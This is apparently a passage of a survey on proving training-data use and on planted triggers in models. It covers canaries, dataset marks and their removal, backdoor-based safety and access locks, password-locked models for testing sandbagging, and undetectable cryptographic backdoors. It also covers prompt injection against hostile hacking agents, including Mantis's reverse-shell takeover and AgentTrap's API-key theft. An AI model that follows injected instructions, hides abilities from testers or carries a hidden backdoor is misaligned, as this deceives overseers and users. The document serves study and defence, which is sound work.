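
Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why such a guess is poor evidence. The accuser has to show that the false positive rate is small:

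FPR = P( T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x ).

Here x is her text, f is the model, T is the test score, and S is the range of scores she treats as suspicious. To measure this rate, she would need to train the same model many times without her text, but she doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing.

Researchers have tried to avoid retraining the model by comparing the suspect text with text the model can't have seen. A newspaper might compare its older articles with ones published after the model's training cut-off date. But the newer articles mention new people and events, so the model may predict them less accurately even if it wasn't trained on the older ones. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this problem, but the developer may have last collected the newspaper's pages a year earlier, in which case neither group was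 in the training data.

Even unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, because publishing a work changes what else is on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, news and encyclopaedia pages about him. The same problem affects anyone whose work other people quote or discuss.

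Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests also often flag items that resemble the training data but were not in it. They imagine a court case in which the accused company discredits an auditor by running the auditor's test on such items.

### How a random canary repairs the test

The accuser can avoid these problems by making a random choice before publishing. A *canary* is a meaningless string that she adds to her text to look for later. Suppose that a newspaper lists 1,000 strings of random characters, draws one with equal probability, and hides it in the code of an article's web page, where readers don't see it but a program that collects the page copies it.

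After a company releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and sorts them. The published string comes first. If the model never saw it, the draw had nothing to do with the model, and each of the 1,000 strings was equally likely to be the published one. The probability that it would come first is therefore

p = 1/1,000 = 0.001.

In general, the probability that the string ranks among the first k of N by chance is at most k/N. If it had come twentieth, the p-value would have been 0.02. The test doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what else it was trained on. It works even if the model ranks one string far above the rest for some unrelated reason, because the newspaper had only one chance in 1,000 of drawing that string.

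The calculation is valid only if the newspaper draws the string at random and fixes the full list in advance. The string must also be useless to everyone else, so that publishing it doesn't affect other pages. If the newspaper tests 100 articles, each with its own canary, and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one comes first by luck is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or almost 10%. If it instead chooses two articles in advance and both canaries come first, the p-value is one in a million.

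Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is long passages that the model reproduces word for word and is very unlikely to have produced by chance. The other is a statistical watermark in text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the language model that writes the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on that text picks up some of the preference. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) showed this for a language model fine-tuned on instructions and answers that another model had written. Zhang and colleagues report that detection can work when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. The method is more useful to AI companies than to novelists, because novelists would have to let a program choose some of their words.

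### Random keys for images and text

Bouaziz and colleagues applied the same principle to image datasets. Their secret keys are pictures of pure random noise, each with a randomly drawn label. The keys never appear in the dataset. Instead, the protector perturbs 0.1% of the ordinary pictures so that training on them also teaches the model the keys:

max over δ of cos( ∇L(key), Σ ∇L(x + δ) ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

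The first gradient shows how the parameters would change if a surrogate model trained directly on the key, and the second shows how they change when it trains on the perturbed pictures. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the perturbed pictures has a similar effect to training on the key. People don't normally ask a classifier to label random noise, so the planted answers shouldn't affect honest users.

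To test a suspect model, the protector asks for its ten most likely labels for each key. An unrelated ImageNet model has a 10 in 1,000 chance of including the right label. The protector then computes the p-value with the same binomial calculation as for Adi and colleagues' triggers, using a chance of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

With ten keys, models trained on the marked data matched 87.5% of the keys on average. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ combines four trained models, but a protector usually has only one suspect model. Nine matches out of ten in a single model give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, which is still more than enough evidence. The evidence is much weaker if the service shows only its top label, because the models then matched just one key in ten, which an unrelated model would do about 1% of the time.

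The method also depends on the protector guessing correctly how the opponent trains. When the two edited the training pictures differently, matches fell to 32.5%. When they also used different kinds of network, the models matched about one key in ten or fewer, even with ten labels to choose from. An unrelated model would match at least one key almost 10% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that the data was used. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts the method to sound recordings.

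*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) extended it to language models trained from scratch. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a reply of up to ten more. A program searches for other text whose effect on training resembles that of the secret, and the protector scatters copies of this text through her data. The reply never appears in the data, so the opponent can't block it with a filter for memorised text.

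The protector sends the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the reply is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, an unrelated model would include all five tokens of a random reply with probability

(20/49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷.

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, four secrets with five-token replies gave a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵, although the planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. A membership test on 1,000 samples of ordinary training text gave a much weaker 0.02. The planted text didn't noticeably change the model's scores on standard tests. Larger models learned the secrets more easily. The team trained on at most ten billion tokens and didn't test whether the secrets survive later fine-tuning.

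### How opponents remove dataset marks

The planted text in *Winter Soldier* is nonsense, and a standard program for removing low-quality pages caught every piece of it. Many developers run such programs anyway, so they could remove the marks without knowing about them. Canaries made of random characters may fail in the same way.

*Deduplication*, the removal of repeated text, is another risk. A canary works best if it appears on many pages, because models memorize repeated text better. A developer who removes duplicates may leave only one copy. Bouaziz and colleagues present their method as an alternative to marks that deduplication can defeat, but they inserted the planted text repeatedly and didn't test what happens if the developer deletes the duplicates.

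Mixing marked data with other data weakens the mark, even if nobody intends it. In *Winter Soldier*, the secret was still detectable when planted tokens made up 0.001% of the training data. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, that share would be 100 million tokens, though a larger model might need fewer. *Data Taggants* leaves open what happens when an opponent trains on part of the marked dataset or combines it with others.

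Deliberate removal can be more thorough. *Mendata* (2023) describes a program that cleans manipulated training data and presents the program as an attack on radioactive data. After it cleaned CIFAR-10 data containing ordinary backdoors, the triggers worked only 5% to 8% of the time, while accuracy stayed between 86% and 91%. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that tries to leave the mark behind by transferring selected knowledge to a new model through a separate set of examples. Its tests covered 11 ways of marking or fingerprinting datasets.

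*Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack on dataset marks in image generators fine-tuned on a small collection. The attack finds the marked samples by how the model's features settle during training, removes words from their captions one at a time to identify the trigger, and then edits the model so that the trigger no longer works. It succeeded against four kinds of mark on three datasets. An attacker always has the marked data, so dataset marks are more exposed than a trigger that a company trains into its own model and never publishes.

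### What the protector needs for a dispute

Many of these tests depend on information that a commercial service may not provide.

| Test | What the protector needs from the suspect |
|---|---|
| Watermark in one picture | A copy of the picture, but no access to a model |
| Radioactive data | The model's parameters, or full probabilities for a weaker test |
| Dataset backdoor | Probabilities, or labels for a weaker test |
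| Domain watermark | Probabilities |
| Data taggants | The ten most likely labels |
| Random canary | The model's loss on every candidate string |
| *Winter Soldier* | The 20 most likely tokens at each step |

An accused company could stop providing probabilities or refuse strange-looking prompts. The protector should therefore record her results before she complains, or ask an independent auditor with full access to run the test.

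The protector also needs to show that she made her random choices honestly. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), which examines counterfeit dataset marks, defines a standard backdoor test that takes only a model, a trigger and a label as inputs. Such a test can't show who chose the trigger or when. The remedies for false claims about models apply here too. She can publish a dated commitment to the marked data, the keys and the exact test, and an independent party can draw the keys or canaries.

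When a test gives a p-value of 0.001, the chance that the accused company is innocent can still be much higher than one in 1,000. Suppose a newspaper tests 1,000 models and only one of them used its articles. Even if the test always catches that one, it will also flag about one innocent model, so about half the accusations will be wrong. Requiring two independent canaries to each come first would reduce the expected number of false accusations to about 0.001. The newspaper should report every model and canary it tested, including the failures.

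A successful test shows that marked data reached the training set, but not how it got there. The developer may have downloaded a copy from another website or bought a collection without knowing what was in it. The test also can't link the data to a particular output. In August 2026, Webb Wright described a study by Zheng Dai and other MIT researchers in Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*. According to MIT News, the study found that AI-generated pictures often can't be traced to training data. A mark could help an artist show that a company broke a licence forbidding training, but it wouldn't show that a generated picture came from one of her paintings.

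## Can a secret trigger lock a model's behaviour?

The triggers and dataset marks described so far provide evidence after somebody has copied something. Some developers instead want a trigger to control what a model does while it is in use. They plant it like any other backdoor but choose behaviour that protects somebody.

A *safety trigger* turns on safe behaviour. The company that runs the model adds it to every request, and users never see it. An *access trigger* works like a password. It unlocks an ability that is otherwise unavailable, so authorised users need to have it.

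Safety triggers and access triggers fail in opposite ways. A model may answer dangerous questions if its safety trigger is missing. A user who learns that trigger gains nothing by typing it, because it only makes the model more cautious, but someone who can influence the model's training could use it to undo the protection. When an access trigger is missing, the model refuses, which is only a nuisance for someone who forgot the password. But anyone who obtains a leaked access trigger can use the restricted ability.

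### BackdoorAlign: a hidden prefix that keeps a model safe

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models by uploading examples. This can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers removed it from one of OpenAI's models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The company can add its own safety examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals, but it normally needs many.

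Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, found a way to manage with very few. Their method, known as BackdoorAlign, has four steps:

1. The provider prepares a handful of safety examples.
2. It puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens at the start of the system prompt in each one.
3. It mixes these examples into the customer's data and fine-tunes the model on everything.
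4. When people use the model, it adds the same prefix to the system prompt of every request.

The training minimises

Σ over customer's examples of −log p(a | s, u) + Σ over safety examples of −log p(a | k + s, u),

where s is the system prompt, u the user's question, a the answer and k the secret prefix. The model learns the customer's answers without the prefix and refusals with it. Harmful examples in the customer's data may even strengthen the link, because they show the model what to do when the prefix is absent.

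In the main test, the attacker uploaded 100 harmful examples and the provider added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. The team also counted an attack as successful whenever an answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Treatment | Harmfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before the attack | 1.11 | 3.3% |
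| | Attack, no defence | 4.68 | 94.9% |
| | Attack, 11 ordinary safety examples | 2.49 | 34.9% |
| | Attack, BackdoorAlign | 1.22 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Before the attack | 1.25 | 5.5% |
| | Attack, no defence | 4.86 | 75.6% |
| | Attack, 11 ordinary safety examples | 4.55 | 60.0% |
| | Attack, BackdoorAlign | 1.73 | 14.9% |

BackdoorAlign restored Llama's safety almost completely. GPT-3.5 still answered harmful questions nearly three times as often as before the attack, but far less often than with ordinary safety examples. The defence also worked when the attacker hid the 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones that taught Llama to summarise conversations. The attack's success rate fell from 72% to 10.6%, and the summaries were almost as good.

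BackdoorAlign works only if the provider runs the model. Without the secret prefix, attack success on Llama rose from 3.6% to 26.2%, and a customer who could download the model could leave the prefix out. The provider also has to control the fine-tuning, because adding the prefix to a model trained on ordinary safety examples barely lowered attack success, from 34.9% to 33.1%.

The prefix must stay secret from customers too. A customer who guessed it could put it before harmful answers in their own training data and break the link. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against a common phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant". Random tokens also worked better than a readable prompt of about the same length, with which 7.3% of attacks succeeded.

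A customer who knew the method but not the prefix might try to teach the model to ignore all such prefixes by putting many different random ones before harmful answers. The results don't show whether this would work, because the 100 harmful examples came from an earlier study of the attack and weren't designed to defeat a hidden prefix.

### Passwords for knowledge and for stolen accounts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, used an access trigger to restrict part of what a language model knows. For example, a doctor with the key could ask about prescription drugs while the public would get a refusal. The key is ten random tokens in the system prompt. Training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

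−log σ( β log [f(y₁ | k, x) / f₀(y₁ | k, x)] − β log [f(y₂ | k, x) / f₀(y₂ | k, x)] ).

Here x is the question, k the key, f the model in training and f₀ its starting version. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting version. The loss falls as the preferred answer y₁ becomes more likely relative to the rejected answer y₂. For a restricted question, y₁ is the detailed answer and y₂ the refusal when the key is present, and the reverse when it is absent.

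A version of Llama 3 chose correctly between answering and refusing on 99.8% of medical questions. Results were weaker when the team locked facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. Accuracy across three models was still between 95% and 98%, but the models were allowed to answer most of the test questions. The accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that the three models answered about 17%, 1% and 11% of the locked questions without the key. This is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that the models refused every locked question when given a wrong key.

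The test of wrong keys tried ten random keys at each of three lengths. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token keys, and a random guess is very unlikely to work. The key is much more likely to leak than to be guessed. Liu and colleagues warn about leaks and acknowledge that a single fixed key is hard to update. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a lock with several keys. The lock uses secret transformations to scramble the model's internal values unless a request contains a correct key.

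An *identity lock* protects a fine-tuned model that runs on somebody else's servers. The organisation that ordered the fine-tuning gets an API key, a code that its software sends with each request. A thief who obtains the key can use the model. Su, Gao and colleagues (*Identity Lock*, 2025) added a second secret, a phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". They put the phrase before 90% of the training questions, left it off the other 10%, and changed the answers to those 10% to "Sorry, I don't know."

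Without the phrase, most of the six open models they tested then refused nearly every question, although one still answered 14% of the questions in one set. They also used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to lock GPT-4o mini. Without the phrase, the locked model answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19% of medical questions in a dialogue format.

The lock's security depends heavily on the choice of phrase. With "Vivid" as the secret word, the synonyms "Bright" and "Lively" opened the lock more than 99% of the time, and the unrelated word "Spark" opened it 33% of the time. An invented name, "SylphicMind", was safer, but "EtherealMind" still opened that lock almost every time. Language models tend to treat similar words alike, which is a serious flaw in a password system. A thief who finds the API key in a program's code may also find the secret phrase next to it.

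Opponents can also try to get past a lock with persuasive prompts. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) tested password locks against programs that search for such prompts. The strongest program got past the lock in 68% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and the locked ability. The tests counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of those replies may have been incorrect.

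### How much retraining opens a lock

An opponent with the model's parameters can remove the lock by training the model further. The best evidence comes from research into a safety testing problem, that a model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities behind a password, then tried to recover them without it.

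Researchers trained models with about seven billion parameters to imitate a strong model when a password was present and a much weaker one when it was absent. They then fine-tuned these locked models on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

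Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including abilities behind different passwords. The team could often recover an ability even without good examples, by letting the model try many answers and rewarding the correct ones. Training on poor examples recovered less of the ability. These results help testers but undermine password locks as protection, because an opponent needs little data and almost no computing power to break them.

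*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports success with retraining, on a model with 70 billion parameters. It adds that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model hides for other reasons. This caveat matters to testers, and it further weakens the case for using such locks as protection.

The parameters can also reveal the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt starts with a planted phrase. Someone who could only question the model would have to guess the phrase, but the researchers could read it from the fine-tuned parameters. Leaving a password out of the documentation is therefore not enough to keep it secret if the model is public.

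Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Authority Backdoor*, tried to make a lock that still works after someone steals the model's parameters. Their image classifier works only if each picture contains a pattern derived from tiny manufacturing differences in an authorised chip. They trained it on correctly labelled pictures with the pattern and on pictures without the pattern that had random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 it scored 94.1% with the pattern and 6.0% without.

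They then simulated an opponent who knew that a lock existed and had the parameters and some correctly labelled pictures. This opponent searched for any pattern that would restore the classifier's accuracy, and defeated the first version. The second version adds random noise to many copies of each picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. Against this version, the search reached an accuracy of only 9.3%, no better than using no pattern.

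The vote comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change to a picture smaller than a radius R can alter the result:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. But the genuine pattern has to alter the result, so it must lie outside this radius, where an opponent may also look. The guarantee also covers only changes to the picture. It doesn't apply to an opponent who retrains the classifier, and someone with labelled pictures can do that.

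### What *Backdoor4Good* tested

*Backdoor4Good*, the March 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, treats safety triggers and access triggers as examples of one general design. A trigger T is a short tag in the system prompt, A is a test of whether the tag is present, and U is the useful behaviour it should produce:

f(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and the original model's answer otherwise.

There is no separate program for A. The model learns to recognise the tag by minimising

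E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over ordinary examples + λ · E[ℓ(f(T + x), U(x))] over examples with the trigger,

where ℓ is the loss, y is the normal answer and λ sets the weight of the new behaviour. The team used 200 examples of each kind and planted four behaviours:

- refusing harmful requests
- answering in a friendly style
- giving a privileged medical answer instead of a referral to a doctor
- stating who made the model

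They tested each behaviour on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the trigger worked every time. The two exceptions were on Gemma, where the trigger worked 94% of the time for style and 82% for medical access. Without the trigger, the planted behaviour appeared at most 4% of the time. Ten to twenty trigger examples were enough for two of the models, and training took a few minutes.

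Li and colleagues compared the altered models with the originals on five standard tests and concluded that the differences were marginal. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, every altered model scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. On another test, with three possible answers, scores ranged from 36% to 56%. A model already close to guessing has little ability left to lose. The differences were more than marginal on film reviews, where Qwen's score varied between 72% and 86% depending on which behaviour the team had planted.

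To test resistance to tampering, the team fine-tuned the models again on either general instructions or programming tasks. The triggers mostly survived the general instructions, but the programming tasks weakened some of them, and the safety behaviour was especially fragile in certain models. Both are ordinary updates that a customer might make without thinking about the trigger. No informed opponent tried to remove the trigger, guess it or override the model's behaviour with persuasive prompts. Given how quickly Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their models, these results are not evidence that the access trigger would stop a thief.

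Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works best if nobody rewrites the system prompt, which a thief can do. All four triggers worked well together in two of the models, but combining them in Gemma made the access trigger much less reliable. A developer therefore can't test each trigger separately and assume that they will work together.

### Digital signatures as triggers

Every lock described so far relies on a model learning to recognise something, which it may do imprecisely. Cryptography can make the lock exact. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show how much harm a dishonest company could do, but a protector could use the same construction.

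A *digital signature* involves two keys. The owner uses a private signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. If the scheme is secure, nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company splits each application into a message m, which contains most of the details, and a small remainder z, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It then delivers the classifier

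h′(m, z) = the company's chosen answer if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise,

where h is the honest classifier. The company can secretly sell signatures to applicants who want a loan. An ordinary application has almost no chance of containing a valid signature by accident, so the classifier is as accurate as the honest one.

Outsiders can't forge the trigger, because each signature is valid for only one message. A rejected applicant can't reuse the digits from a friend's successful application, because a different name and income need a different signature. The researchers call this property *non-replicability*. An ordinary password lacks it, since anyone who sees it once can use it with any application.

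A protector could build a better access lock with digital signatures. Authorised software would sign each request, and a thief who intercepted a signed request could repeat it but not sign a new one. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who has the model's parameters. If the restricted ability is in the same file, that person could remove the check and use the ability directly.

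Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a developer can rebuild any neural network so that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it. The rebuilt network gives the same answers and is of similar size, but the gradient of any loss with respect to its parameters is zero. This would stop the simple retraining that removes learned locks, but not an opponent who edits the network in other ways, since the proof covers only updates that follow the gradient.

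### Why users can't rule out a backdoor

The bank can't feasibly discover the backdoor by testing, because it would have to forge a signature. It would need to find an application on which h′ and h disagree, and any such application contains a valid signature. Having the classifier's code wouldn't help it find such an application, although the bank might notice the signature check in the code.

A second construction hides the backdoor from someone who inspects everything. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. To tell the two sets of numbers apart, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard for any computer. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because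 the same secret change works on every input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later combined signatures with *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its code doesn't reveal how. The resulting backdoor is both hidden and impossible to copy, and the paper extends the approach to language models.

Some backdoors can be detected, as when researchers read the planted phrase from a model's parameters, but these proofs show that a clean test result can't rule one out. This is a problem for companies that plant triggers for good reasons. Li and colleagues call for tools that list a model's triggers and check them against a declared policy. Such a tool could confirm the declared triggers but couldn't guarantee that there are no others, so customers would still have to trust the company.

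Customers can reduce the risk without detecting a backdoor. They can demand a cryptographic proof of the model's training, but this takes a lot of computation and must cover the random numbers used in training. They can also add noise to each input to disrupt a signature hidden in it. This works only if they know roughly how large the trigger's changes are, and a company that knows about the noise can design a trigger to survive it.

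### Comparison with an ordinary access check

Most online services control access through user accounts, without training a password into a model. When a user logs in, the server looks up what the account may do. The operator can cancel one account without affecting the others, limit how often it is used and record its use. A password trained into the model offers none of these controls, and changing it requires retraining.

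Liu and colleagues argue that an external check is too blunt for knowledge inside a model. If a model's answers mix public and restricted knowledge, a filter may have to block them all, even when public knowledge would have been enough. Keeping a separate model for each combination of features that customers can buy is also impractical. He and colleagues count 2ᴺ − 1 models for N features sold separately, or 15 models for four features.

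*Locket* avoids both problems without a password. The developer trains one adapter per feature, and attaching it makes the model refuse to use that feature. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for the features the customer hasn't paid for, which takes about one second. The model refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and the strongest search program got past the locks at most 5% of the time. Performance on the other features fell by no more than 7%. The model still needs training to refuse reliably, but access depends on the customer's login, so users have no secret phrase to share or steal. The locks are in the adapters, though, so anyone who stole the base model would get every feature.

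A trained trigger is more useful when a legitimate customer has fine-tuned the model to answer harmful questions, because a login check won't stop someone with a valid account. BackdoorAlign lets the provider restore refusals with only 11 safety examples and 150 extra tokens per request. A separate program that screens the model's answers might also work, but the main experiments compared BackdoorAlign only with ordinary safety examples.

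An identity lock can add protection when the model runs on another company's servers and a thief with the API key can bypass the organisation's own login. The secret phrase mainly helps until somebody notices the theft, after which cancelling the key is a better remedy.

If a thief has the model itself, the login check no longer protects it, and the only remaining protection is the lock trained into the model. That lock may stop someone who just wants to run the model, but a thief who knows how to fine-tune may be able to unlock it by training on only one good example.

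## Can injected instructions stop hostile AI agents?

A protector can use prompt injection against a model that somebody else trained and runs, because she only has to write text that the opponent's model will read. To plant a trigger in a model, she would have to control its training. Prompt injection could protect computer systems against hostile AI agents. An *AI agent* is a program that lets a language model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next.

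Criminals already use such agents. ARTEX, a free program that combines several of them, came out in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late August, criminals and spies were using it and sometimes gained high-level access to a system within hours. ARTEX's author withdrew the program in October.

### Why an attacking agent has to read its target's replies

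An attacking agent works in a loop. It might scan a server to see which services are running, pick one that looks weak, try to log in, and read the reply before choosing its next command. The agent needs the replies to tell whether the login worked, but the server's owner controls what they contain.

A defender can use prompt injection to give a hostile agent an instruction or false information, such as a fake password. Developers train models not to follow instructions found in outside material, but training an attacking model to ignore false information is much harder. The model needs information from the target, and a fake password looks real until someone tries it.

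### How Mantis turns injection on the attacker

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe Mantis, a program that protects a server even if its owner doesn't know which weaknesses it has or which model is attacking it. It works in four steps:

1. Mantis starts a decoy service beside the real ones. This might be a file server that accepts anonymous logins, or a login page with an obvious database flaw.
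2. It waits for a visitor to exploit the decoy's weakness, which an ordinary user has no reason to do.
3. It adds an instruction to the decoy's next reply, formatted so that a person using a terminal or browser doesn't see it.
4. The agent's model reads the raw text, including the instruction, and usually follows it.

Waiting for the break-in helps confirm that the visitor is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. An instruction presented as the next step of the attack worked better than a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions.

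The owner chooses what the instruction should achieve. The passive option sends the agent into a *tarpit*, an endless fake file system. Whenever the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates more folders with tempting names and tells the agent to keep looking. Mantis can list thousands of folders at once. This would make a person suspicious, but the agents in the tests kept going, and the long lists made each step more expensive for their operator.

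In the active option, the server's owner uses injected instructions to get the agent to run a command that opens a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets her control the attacker's machine. She could then collect evidence or shut down the attack, though this may be illegal.

The team tested Mantis against three attack agents, mainly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers, and the team ran each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke in six to ten times out of ten. With Mantis, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis trapped the agent or took control of its machine in about 95% of runs. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent had failed to attack the decoy web page correctly and moved on to a real service before receiving the instruction.

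All three machines were rated very easy. In one way this made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could find the real weakness in a few steps. But the use of such easy machines also shows how limited the agents of 2024 were. On two harder machines, the best agent failed in all ten attempts even when there was no defence.

### Cloaks, honeytokens and traps

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, describe 15 ways to plant misleading text in files, web pages and server messages. Only one requires prompt injection. The others include:

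- false notices that the owner has already fixed a weakness
- wrong version numbers, which lead the agent to try attacks that can't work
- files that refer to one another in a circle
- passwords with special characters that a language model copies differently from a person, so that their use reveals what kind of intruder it is

The team tested most of these techniques on three attack agents with four models. The planted text had its intended effect in 55% to 68% of cases on average, depending on the model. This measure is generous because the team counted false information as a success once it reached the agent's notes, even if the agent could still have completed its attack.

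With models from 2024, injecting an instruction made a few techniques more effective but most less effective, often because the model detected the manipulation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues concluded that injection might not be reliable in the long term.

They also ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines with one agent, PentestGPT, using GPT-4o. They planted ten pieces of text on each machine and made three attempts per machine with the defence and three without. The agent never found a way in during the 33 defended attempts, and it exploited the entry point in 14 of the 33 undefended ones. The defence's reported success rate of 100% includes four machines that the agent never exploited even without the defence.

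The researchers then tried to make the agent resistant. A warning in its system prompt reduced the success of planted text from 84% to about 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of ordinary text, which made it useless for attacking. A majority vote among several detectors was a better compromise. Planted text then worked 14% of the time, and the agent rejected 25% of ordinary text. If each piece of planted text misleads the agent with probability s, the chance that at least one of n pieces works is

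P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 0.14 and n = 10, this is about 78%. However, the formula assumes that the pieces work independently, and an agent that recognises one trick will probably recognise similar ones.

### Tests on the agents of 2026

Newer models are harder to distract. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed decoys and injections against six recent models. On average, the decoys and injections affected the agent's behaviour in fewer than four of its first 20 steps.

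In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tried to get attacking agents to hand over the API keys for their own model accounts. Their decoy adapts its replies to the agent's behaviour and eventually asks for a key as if it were needed for the attack. They tested eight agents, each with two models, and made three attempts with each combination. The table combines their results by model family.

| Models | Real target broken into, no defence | Real target broken into, with AgentTrap | API key captured |
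|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 29 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

AgentTrap made almost no difference to the agents that used Claude. Their models refused the request, identifying it as an attempt to steal a credential. All nine keys came from two of the five agents that used DeepSeek, and the cheaper Flash model revealed twice as many as Pro. Claude and DeepSeek ran in different agents, so the gap isn't entirely due to the models. One DeepSeek agent, Strix, couldn't have revealed its key even if its model had complied, because it ran its attack tools in a separate environment without access to the key.

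Two of Mantis's creators have since moved away from injection. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that models and the programs around them increasingly resist injected instructions. Its decoys require the agent to complete a plausible task, such as writing a short record of a system change, before it gets what it requested. The wording of the agent's answer helps identify the model that wrote it. Together with any model name the agent gives, the wording identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. The decoys don't stop the attack, but they can help identify the model even if the agent ignores injected instructions.

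### Moving the intruder to a copy

Roh and colleagues combined decoys with an older security technique, moving an intruder to a copy of the system. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's code, predicts where an intruder will attack, and designs fake pages and passwords. This cost about $2 per application. While the application runs, a simple program watches for visitors who use a fake password, open a decoy or send an attack to one of the predicted places. It then redirects everything the visitor does to an isolated copy.

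| Attacker | Applications attacked | Real ones broken into, no defence | Real ones broken into, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek V4 Flash | the same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

The ARTEX result on the 40 applications is slightly weaker than it looks. Two of the defended runs never started, and seven didn't count because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool, though it didn't break in during those seven either.

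The defence worked even when the model wasn't fooled. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret as genuine, yet it broke into far fewer real applications with the defence in place. ARTEX's attacks often succeeded, but against the copy instead of the real application. In over half of the valid ARTEX runs, the visitor revealed itself by attacking a predicted place, which ordinary intrusion detection might also have noticed. Roh and colleagues didn't compare their method with simply blocking the visitor then, so it is unclear how much the decoys and the copy add.

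The experiment also gave each attacker a single identity. A real attacker might switch addresses every few requests, and the program would have to detect the attacker again after each switch.

AgentSnare keeps the agent busy by expanding its decoy as the agent explores. In tests on 15 web applications with four attacking models, about half of the agents' actions went into the decoy, and no model achieved a real break-in on any application within three attempts. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, draws on almost 11,000 decisions by 21 models and likewise concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. The company sells security products, so its conclusion needs independent confirmation.

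### What happens when the agent expects decoys

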